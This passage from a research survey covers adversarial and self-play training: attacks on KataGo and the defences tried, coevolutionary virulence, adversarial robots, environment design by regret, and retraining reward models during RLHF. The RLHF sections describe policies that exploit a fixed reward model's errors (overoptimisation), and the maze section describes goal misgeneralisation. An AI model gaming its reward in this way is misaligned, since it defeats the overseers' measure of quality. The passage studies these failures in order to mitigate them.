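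PSRO's behavior depends on this rule. If the rule puts all the weight on the newest policy, PSRO is the endless cycle described above. If it weights every policy equally, PSRO is fictitious play. The rule can also pick the mixture that is least exploitable by the policies found so far. Under this last rule, if the pool for rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock, the method adds paper. The best mixture of rock and paper is then all paper, so the method adds scissors. With all three in the pool, the best mixture is a third of each, and no new policy can beat it. The method finds the moves in the same order as the cycle, but stops after three because the pool keeps the old ones.

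A pool of opponents can cover all three moves in rock-paper-scissors. In a large game, the pool protects a player only against the kinds of strategy it contains, and a policy trained to play well may never produce unusual ones.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, dealt with this by training some players only to find weaknesses. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes a "league" with three kinds of player, all of which first learned to imitate human games:

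| Player | Trains against |
|---|---|
| Main agents | Themselves and all frozen past players |
| Main exploiters | The main agents |
| League exploiters | All frozen past players |

AlphaStar had three main agents, one for each of StarCraft's playable races, according to *TStarBot-X* (2020), a smaller project modelled on it. From time to time each player adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. After doing so, an exploiter can return to its starting point, the imitation of human play, and begin a new search. An exploiter doesn't have to be good at StarCraft. A trick that beats only the current main agent is useful, because the main agent will keep facing that trick until it learns to counter it.

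In online games against people, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. This is only partly a held-out test, because AlphaStar had started by imitating human games. The ranking also measures average performance, and a program can rank very high while still having a flaw that online opponents don't find because they can't play it millions of times to search for one.

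### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

The humanoids that Bansal and colleagues trained had such flaws. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained *adversarial policies* against them, which are players trained only to make one particular opponent fail. But the humanoids played below human level, so their flaws might have come from limited skill, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. A superhuman player would be a better test.

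In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, and before each move it searches through possible continuations. The number of positions it examines is called the number of *visits*. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

The attacker trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but couldn't see the network's weights. It started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to the full program, so Wang and colleagues gave it a curriculum. The attacker first played an early version of KataGo from the program's published training history, moved on to a later version whenever its win rate passed a threshold, and finally faced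 the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

The first attack exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computers. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training used. Wang and colleagues then blocked KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

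They repeated the training against the patched program, and this time the attacker found the *cyclic attack*. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group with a large ring of stones, while surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, as a human would. Instead, it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

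This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of games against it at 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting that would take a powerful home computer over an hour per move. Training the attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor). Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computation used for KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later revised the estimate to 10%.

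The attacker is still not good at Go. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. This is another rock-paper-scissors loop, though theory had suggested that such loops in Go should fade as players get better.

Other superhuman programs share the flaw. Without any further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Because the attacker loses to amateurs, it would be expected to win none. A Go expert on the team then learned the attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

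### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By the following May, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the new version, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

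Tseng and colleagues tested this defence at a later stage, along with two others. The table shows how well new attackers did against each defence. "Compute" compares the attacker's total training, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the defender's.

| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker wins | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
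| Known positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Known positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New architecture | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

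By then, training on known positions had raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting version of KataGo lost to a new attack, the gift attack, in which it needlessly gives the attacker two stones to capture. KataGo expects to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. More search largely fixed this mistake but helped less against the cyclic attack, which still worked with a larger, oblong ring.

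The second defence is the closest thing in Go to an evaluator that grows stricter in response to the policy. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, the defender trained until it reliably beat the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the improved defender.

With at least 16 visits per move, the defender typically beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. Later training did not undo what it had learned, probably because its training data still included games from every round. But the tenth attacker in the series, trained against the final defender, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. A developer who tested the defender only on the earlier attackers would have missed this weakness and called the training a success.

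A separate attacker was a better test, because it had no contact with the intermediate defenders. It started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the ring, and it found its own cyclic attack. After training with 5% of the defender's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 256 visits, it learned to beat the hardened defender sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat ordinary KataGo.

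The nine rounds did give some protection. At 4,096 visits the new attacker's win rate dropped to 4%, and further training barely raised it, whereas the original attack had won 97% of games against the undefended program. But the defence also weakened ordinary play. The KataGo version from before the nine rounds beat the hardened one in 66% of ordinary games at 4,096 visits. The experiment also doesn't show that the rounds had to come in order, since no defender trained against all the attackers at once.

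The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suspected that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. The new program played at about the level of top humans when it searched heavily, but it lost 78% of games to an adapted cyclic attack. Most of the 467% in the table comes from training the original attacker. Adapting it took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the new program.

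### Later results in Go

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original cyclic attack, this design cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, the games were fixed, so the test did not include attackers that could adapt to the new network. KataGo had also learned to resist the original attack before new attackers beat it.

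Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutional networks as the cause of the vulnerability and named self-play as a likely remaining candidate. But the networks that Ju and colleagues compared had learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play, and the purely convolutional one was still very vulnerable. Self-play may therefore be only one of the ways that a network ends up with too few examples of dangerous rings.

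In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). The match provides little evidence about adversarial attacks. The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) explains that Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game, he won by protecting that lead with careful, conventional play.

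A month later the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports the remark but includes no games to support it. Ke credited the discovery to researchers who set very weak programs against strong ones, so he was probably describing the cyclic attack rather than a new one.

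### Why the guarantee doesn't reach Go

Go is a two-player, zero-sum game, so it meets the first condition for the guarantee. It fails the others mainly because of its size. With about $10^{172}$ possible positions, no training run can find the best response to an opponent, only a good one among the moves it tries. KataGo also plays with its latest network rather than an average over its whole history.

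Self-play makes some of the untried moves especially hard to find because the same network evaluates the position for both sides. If it wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, it won't defend the ring when playing one colour or attack it when playing the other. A copy can therefore be an ideal opponent for learning but still fail to expose such mistakes. A separately trained attacker doesn't share the network's error and is rewarded when it wins by exploiting it.

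In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of Tseng and colleagues' study, KataGo's developer adds that rings are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little data to learn about them. Rings also vary enormously, since they may be large or small, the group inside may be alive or dead, and other groups may be racing to capture it. Once an attacker finds one weakness, its training doesn't push it to look for more. On this account, each of the nine rounds fixed the weakness for one or two varieties and left most others exploitable. Humans learn the general rule, so they don't need an example of every variety.

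If the problem is coverage, more varied attackers should help. The main obstacle is the computation needed to train them, which in the nine-round experiment was 18 times that needed to train the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a player fails, without training an attacker. A defender could practise on many more weaknesses this way, provided the search finds ones as serious as the ring.

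Tseng and colleagues also suggest PSRO and other methods designed to approach an unexploitable strategy. Such methods have beaten professionals at poker and have scaled to Stratego, a board game with far more possible games than Go. Beating professionals doesn't establish that a program is hard to exploit, though, since KataGo also beats them and can still be exploited. Training a new attacker against the finished program, as Wang and colleagues did, would be a more informative test.

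## How strong should the opponent be?

A copy of the policy is always about as strong as the policy. Other opponents, such as a program that writes test cases, a simulated wind or a maze designer, may be much stronger or weaker. If the opponent gets too far ahead, the policy fails every time and stops learning. Researchers who bred programs by simulated evolution ran into this problem long before it came up in training language models.

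### When one side wins everything

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) used simulated evolution to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim was to sort any list of 16 numbers in as few steps as possible, and the shortest known network had 60. Hillis's program kept 65,536 candidate networks, scored each on a sample of lists, and let the better half reproduce with random changes. Its best network had 65 steps, no better than a method from 1962.

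Part of the trouble was that the evaluator was too lenient. After a few generations, almost all the viable networks could sort almost all the test lists, so the tests hardly distinguished between them. Hillis therefore let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for each list that its paired network failed to sort. Networks that evolved against parasites got down to 61 steps. They also kept changing for tens of thousands of generations, while the earlier runs had stalled after a few hundred.

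We can easily check that such a network hasn't merely adapted to its parasites, because a network that sorts all 65,536 possible sequences of 16 zeros and ones can sort any 16 numbers. The cause of the improvement is less certain. Hillis also tried changing the tests over time without evolving them, but he gave details only of the evolved version. He also started every network with the 32 steps that most of the best networks known share, so evolution had to find only the rest.

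Hillis's networks and parasites stayed well enough matched to keep improving. In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock study *disengagement*, which happens when every member of one population beats every member of the other. All members of the same population then have the same score, so selection can't favor the better ones. Both populations drift, often losing abilities they had already gained. Disengagement is more likely when one side has the easier job. In Hillis's setup, for example, it is easier at the start to find a list that is hard to sort than a network that sorts well.

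Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy is to reward parasites for winning less than they could. They divide each parasite's wins by those of the best parasite in its generation to get a score *x* between 0 and 1. The parasite's chance of reproducing then depends on

$$f(x,\lambda)=\frac{2x}{\lambda}-\frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}$$

where λ, the *virulence*, lies between 0.5 and 1. The reward is highest when *x* equals λ:

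| Parasite's score *x* | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 0.75 | Reward at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At the lowest virulence, the best parasite gets no more reward than one that never wins.

They tested this in a deliberately simple game. Each player is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the string with more ones wins. Mutation produced a one 75% of the time in the parasites and 50% of the time in their opponents, the hosts, which gave the parasites a built-in advantage. In a typical run at λ = 1, the populations disengaged twice, the second time for about 250 generations, and fell back towards the 75 and 50 ones that mutation alone would produce. With λ at 0.75 from the start, they stayed engaged throughout, and both reached more ones than mutation alone would produce.

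A gentler opponent also applies less pressure to improve. In a version of the game where a single population plays against itself, and so can't fall far behind its opponents, full virulence (λ = 1) works best. After 600 generations, the players averaged 99 ones at λ = 1, 95 at 0.75 and 75 at 0.5. The opponent should therefore be as strong as it can be without winning everything, and that level changes as both sides improve.

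*Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) adjusts λ automatically, which was more efficient than using a fixed λ on sorting networks and maze navigation. As Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge explain in *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), the rule lowers virulence when the parasites' average score rises above a target and raises it when the score drops below. A target of 0.56 worked in several different problems. Their own method needs no such tuning. When the gap between the two populations grows, it replaces some of the leading population's strongest members with that population's weakest. In the game of ones, this method found solutions about as well as the automatic rule and kept the populations engaged more reliably.

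Cartlidge and Bullock also asked whether keeping the populations varied would work as well as reducing virulence. They divided the points for beating an opponent among everyone who beat it, which rewards beating opponents that few others can. In a game where hosts had to match the parasites' bits, this encouraged the population to split into specialists, which can settle into a stalemate. Reducing virulence helped prevent these stalemates, so its benefit doesn't come from variety alone.

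A similar problem occurs in *generative adversarial networks*, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator produces fake pictures, and a discriminator estimates the probability *D* that a picture is real. In the original formulation, the generator is trained to minimise log(1 − *D*). The slope of this quantity with respect to the discriminator's raw score, which is converted into *D*, is −*D*. The slope has a size of 0.5 when the discriminator gives a fake an even chance of being real. If it gives the fake a probability of only 0.001, the slope is 500 times smaller and the generator learns almost nothing.

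The usual fix is to maximise log *D* instead, which has a slope of 1 − *D*, or 0.999 for the fake that the discriminator has confidently rejected. The discriminator stays as strong as before, but the generator now gets a useful signal even when its fakes are easily detected. However, if the raw score is almost the same for a poor fake and a slightly better one, the generator still gets no useful signal about how to improve.

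### Adversaries that push robots

In reinforcement learning, the opponent can interfere with the policy while it performs a task. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Lerrel Pinto and colleagues, sets up a game between a protagonist, which controls a simulated robot, and an adversary, which applies forces to the robot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. One trains while the other stays fixed, and then they switch. Recent work such as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still uses this game.

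An adversary that can push hard enough will knock the robot over before it learns to stand. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) handles this by hand, tuning the force until the protagonist gets enough practice but can still perform as well as before. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, instead leave the available forces alone and change how well the adversary chooses among them. It picks action *a* with a probability proportional to

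$$\exp\!\big(-J(a)/\alpha\big)$$

where *J(a)* is the return the protagonist can expect after that action, and α is a *temperature*. Suppose the adversary has two possible pushes, one of which costs the robot 1 point more than the other. At a temperature of 10, it chooses the more harmful push 52% of the time, which is barely better than chance. At a temperature of 1 the figure is 73%, and at 0.1 it is over 99.9%.

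Training starts at a high temperature and lowers it while the robot's average return stays above a set threshold. This mastery schedule resembles adding steps to an attack on an image classifier, because the adversary searches better within the same limits. For comparison, Reddi and colleagues used the same pacing to raise the maximum force from near zero, which is more like enlarging the permitted change to an image.

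They tested the methods on 15 simulated control tasks, including hopping and swinging a pole upright, with ten runs of each. In one test, they froze the finished robot and trained a new adversary against it. In the other, there was no adversary, but properties such as mass and friction differed from those in training. The table shows the change relative to robots trained with no adversary at all:

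| Training | Against a new adversary | With changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| Full-strength adversary | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Full strength, with noise added to the learning updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force rises at a preset pace | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force rises as the robot improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Adversary's aim improves as the robot does | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Most of the robots trained against an adversary did worse against a new one than robots trained without any. Reddi and colleagues say this is because the strong forces hindered learning. Both methods that used full strength from the start did especially badly on a sparse-reward version of the pole task. There, the adversary could easily keep the protagonist from succeeding, which is close to disengagement.

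Gradually improving the adversary's aim avoided this, but gradually raising its force with the same pacing did not. This may be because a badly aimed adversary still pushes at full strength, so the robot gets early practice with large disturbances from many directions. The experiment can't confirm this explanation. It also doesn't show that the order of adversaries mattered, because no robot trained against a fixed mixture of well-aimed and badly aimed ones. In the winning method, the robot also had information about how noisy its current adversary was, which may have helped.

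In a separate task, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while an adversary blew wind at it. When the adversary was at full strength from the start, the robot settled on a poor strategy and failed. When the adversary improved during training instead, the robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground while the others moved it forward, and it could withstand wind four times as strong as in training.

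Training can get gradually harder without an adversary. *Domain randomisation* trains a policy in many simulations with randomly chosen sizes, masses and friction, in the hope that the real world falls within the ranges used. In 2019, OpenAI automated the choice of ranges to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Training began in a single simulated environment. A range widened when the policy did well at its edge and narrowed when the policy did badly there.

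OpenAI then tested several policies on a real hand, ten times each, on a sequence of 43 flips and turns. The real hand is a strong held-out test. A policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 1.8 moves before failing. The best automatic version averaged 26.8, getting halfway through the sequence in six attempts and finishing it in two. But an automatic version that had reached only moderately wide ranges averaged 3.8. The wider ranges also took far more training, so we can't tell from these results how much automatic pacing contributed.

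### Hard tasks that can still be solved

An opponent that designs the whole task can easily win by making the task impossible. A maze designer whose only objective is to make the policy fail can seal off the exit, and the policy learns nothing from that maze.

One solution is to reward the designer for the policy's *regret*, the difference between the best possible result and the policy's actual result. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write it as

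$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

where *V* is the expected return of a policy in environment θ. These invented mazes show how regret differs from simple failure. The last column is the strength of the learning signal, *p*(1 − *p*):

| Maze | Best possible success rate | Policy's success rate | Regret | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
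| Winding maze | 100% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Very long maze | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Sealed maze | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded for the agent's failure might choose the sealed maze, but rewarding it for regret removes that incentive because no policy could have done better there.

Researchers usually don't know the best possible result, so they have to estimate it. Michael Dennis and colleagues did this in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) by adding a third learner. In their method, PAIRED, a designer builds an environment, and both a protagonist and an antagonist attempt it. The designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. The designer earns nothing for a sealed maze, because both fail. Once the protagonist can solve simple mazes, the designer has to build more complex ones to keep the antagonist ahead.

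Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack proposed a similar idea in evolutionary computing in 1998. As Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe it, their method rewards tests that are easy for a "friendly" population and hard for a "hostile" one.

Dennis and colleagues report that PAIRED's agents behaved in more complex ways, and coped better with unfamiliar environments, than agents trained on random environments or against a designer rewarded only for making them fail. Later researchers found the method hard to keep stable. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) adds changes such as rewarding the designer and both agents for less predictable behaviour. With these changes, PAIRED performed about as well as simpler methods that save and replay high-regret environments.

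The table also shows a weakness of regret. The very long maze has the highest regret, but the policy always fails it and so gets no learning signal. Regret rules out impossible tasks but not tasks that are far beyond the policy's current ability. PAIRED can avoid this problem because its antagonist is also still learning. If the antagonist can't solve the very long maze either, PAIRED underestimates the maze's regret as zero, and the designer gets more reward for the winding maze.

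In 2024, Alexander Rutherford and colleagues made a different criticism of regret-based methods in *No Regrets*. They found that the commonly used regret estimates tracked the policy's success rate rather than its regret, so agents spent much of their training on environments they had already mastered. Choosing environments by *p*(1 − *p*) worked better in several tasks with pass-or-fail outcomes, including mazes and simulated robot navigation. For training speed, a task that the policy sometimes solves therefore seems a better choice than the one with the highest estimated regret.

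Regret has a different advantage when rare situations matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues imagine a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and returns range from 0 to 1. Always going to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average can end with this policy. A designer that picks high-regret mazes would concentrate on that 1%, where going to the corner does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy is within a small margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its return is within the same margin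 of the best possible for any mixture of the mazes. The proof assumes a perfect designer and a policy that can see the whole maze.

In experiments, a mouse trained on random mazes learned to go for the cheese reliably only if the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of the training mazes. With regret-based selection, 1% was enough, and some versions worked with less. The selection methods found these rare mazes and replayed them far more often. The gain came from choosing better mazes, and none of the experiments tested whether their order mattered.

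The result depended on how accurately the methods estimated regret. In a harder game, the mouse had to collect keys and open chests. Training mazes usually had many chests and few keys, while test mazes had the reverse. One estimator compared the policy's current return with the highest it had achieved in the same maze. If the policy had never done well there, the estimate was too low, and the selection method skipped the mazes the policy needed to train on. With this estimator, the more flexible of the two selection methods did worse than random training. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the best possible return exactly, the same method worked even when only one training maze in 100,000 resembled those in the test.

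Training should sometimes include impossible tasks, because a system in use may have to recognise them. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to handle customer-service requests with unreliable tools. In some episodes trying again could work, in others the model had to switch tools, and in the rest nothing worked and the model was supposed to pass the request on. Over five phases, training moved from mostly the first kind of episode to a mixture. On 402 new tasks with failing tools, the model's success rate rose from 20.1% to 26.4%, with no loss when the tools worked normally.

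Chen and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on the full mixture from the start, so this result isn't evidence for the phases. It also doesn't show that the impossible episodes helped, because the benchmark gives no credit for stopping at the right time. Giving the untrained model notes on which failures tend to clear up and which tools can replace one another raised its success rate to 36.9%, which is more than training alone achieved, and is simpler. Combining the notes with training raised it to 40.8%.

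### Language models that set their own problems

A language model can also act as its own task designer. In several methods from 2025, one copy of a model writes problems and another tries to solve them, and the writer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. Absolute Zero pays the writer 1 − *p*, where *p* is the solver's success rate, but nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. R-Zero pays 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time:

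| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero pushes the problem writer towards problems that the solver can barely solve, while R-Zero favors problems where *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at *p* = 1/2. Both rules make the problems harder as the solver improves, without a preset schedule.

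They also differ in how they check answers. Absolute Zero's problems are about short programs, which can be run to find the right answer. R-Zero has no such check and treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so *p* measures how often the solver gives that answer, rather than how often it is right. The writer's reward is therefore highest for problems where only half of the solver's answers match, and the most common answer to such a problem is less likely to be right than one on which nearly all the attempts agree.

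R-Zero's models improved at maths over three rounds, but the share of correct answer labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. By the third round, training was reinforcing a wrong answer on more than a third of the problems. Matching difficulty more closely to the model's ability can't make up for this indefinitely, because each round adds harder problems with less reliable answers.

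SPICE, another method from 2025, also rewards the writer most for problems that the solver gets right about half the time, but it takes the answers from documents. The writer must base both the question and the answer on a document that the solver never sees. Agreement among the solver's attempts no longer decides which answer is correct, so the solver's uncertainty doesn't make the label less reliable, although the writer can still misread the document. SPICE's models gained an average of 8.9% on maths tests and 9.8% on general reasoning tests.

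## What happens when the reward model is retrained as the policy improves?

SPICE takes its answers from documents, but no document can establish which of two essays is better. For tasks like essay writing, developers usually train the policy with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. As the policy changes, its answers become less like the ones the reward model was trained on, so many developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model.

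A developer who retrains a reward model has less control over the new standard than one who chooses it by rewriting a rubric. The retrained model becomes stricter wherever the new comparisons show that the old one scored outputs too highly.

### How a fixed reward model fails

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when the reward model is not retrained. Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its preferences as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those preferences, and then trained policies with the smaller models. As training continued, the policies' score from the smaller model kept rising, but their score from the 6-billion-parameter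 model peaked and then fell.

They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the policy's answers. Its unit is the nat. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the true reward during reinforcement learning closely follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the reward rises, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the true reward is 2.6 at a distance of 5, peaks at 3.1 near 10, falls to 2.0 at 20, and is below zero at 30.

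Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and finds that they have the same problem.

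Gao and colleagues also used the formula to predict the effect of retraining. Suppose the policy covers the same total distance in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. The true reward then rises by $\beta d\log k$. In the invented example, at a total distance of 20, this gives:

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2.0 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 10.3 |

The second reward model adds 4.2, the third 2.4 and the fourth 1.7. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues left both assumptions for others to test. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they also found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. This matters here because a retrained reward model often learns from more comparisons than the one before.

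### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a new reward model in each of four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter model, used in place of human judges, picked the better answer in each pair. They trained the new reward model on these choices, then trained the policy with it for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. They ran most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

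In the first round, the true reward collapsed as training went on and was negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. In versions that reset the policy to its original weights at the start of every round, the fourth-round policy kept a positive true reward even at high divergences. The gap between the reward model's score and the true reward also narrowed from round to round. The gains flattened after three rounds, and every version still had a little overoptimisation after four.

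The versions differed in which comparisons the reward model learned from. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Drawing an equal sample from each round, with the total held constant, did slightly better than using only the newest comparisons. But by the fourth round the pooled reward model had four times as many comparisons as the others, so its advantage may come from the quantity of data. No version included a reward model trained on an equally large set of comparisons from the original policy.

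The version that used only the newest comparisons is more informative, although it had just four seeds. Its fourth-round reward model learned from as many comparisons as the first-round one, and both the reward model and the policy started from the same weights as in the first round. The main difference was that the compared answers came from a policy that had already trained with a reward model. That was enough to prevent the collapse, which is good evidence that a reward model needs to learn from the kind of answers that policy training produces.

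Wolf and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of old data with less compute by keeping the old reward models and averaging either their scores or their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither average clearly beat the newest model alone. By the fourth round with 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score from any model worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

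### Judges trained on old answers

A judge can go out of date even if nobody uses it to train a policy. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to pick the correct answer from a pair, using olympiad-style maths problems and nine combinations of three base models and three training methods. Both answers in a pair came from the same model. Older or smaller models, which solved about 25% of the problems, wrote one set of pairs, and newer or larger ones, which solved about 45%, wrote another.

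All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models', by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Unfamiliar answers may not explain the whole drop. Each pair needs one right and one wrong answer from the same model, so the stronger models' pairs may come from harder problems. When judges were compared on the same pairs of stronger models' answers, which avoids this problem, those trained on the stronger models' answers were more accurate than those trained on the weaker models' answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

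The retrained judges did about as well as the old ones on the weaker models' answers, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher. A developer who replaces a judge therefore doesn't have to keep the old one to grade older models.

Singh and colleagues also took judges trained on the weaker answers and trained them further on the stronger ones. On the stronger answers, two of the three did about as well as judges trained only on those answers, but the third did 3.3 points worse. So further training can usually update an old judge, though training a new one sometimes works better.

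These losses probably understate what happens during reinforcement learning. The stronger models in the study had never trained with the judges, so they had not learned to favour answers that the judges got wrong. A policy in training gets more reward whenever it produces such an answer.

### Is retraining a curriculum?

If retraining worked as a curriculum, a policy trained with each reward model in turn should beat one trained only with the last. Wolf and colleagues tested policies that carried on from the end of the previous round. These overoptimised again in the second round, and in the third and fourth their average true reward never rose above zero. Policies that were restarted each round, with comparisons sampled in the same way, improved in every round. Policies that started each round from a blend of older and newer weights fell in between. They improved steadily on average but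 never matched the restarted policies, and the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

In the best version, the final policy trained only with the final reward model. The earlier rounds supplied examples for the evaluator, and the final policy kept nothing from the earlier policies. Its success is evidence that a better evaluator helps, but it doesn't support the idea that a policy should train with lenient evaluators first.

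The experiment isn't a fair trial of a curriculum, though, because the first round lasted far too long. After 6,000 steps of training with a weak reward model, a policy is well past the peak in true reward, and the next round starts from that degraded policy. Gao and colleagues' formula also implies that splitting training into rounds helps only if the rounds are short, since any round longer than a distance of 28 lowers the true reward in the invented example. A better test would stop each round near its peak in true reward, then compare continuing from that policy with starting again.

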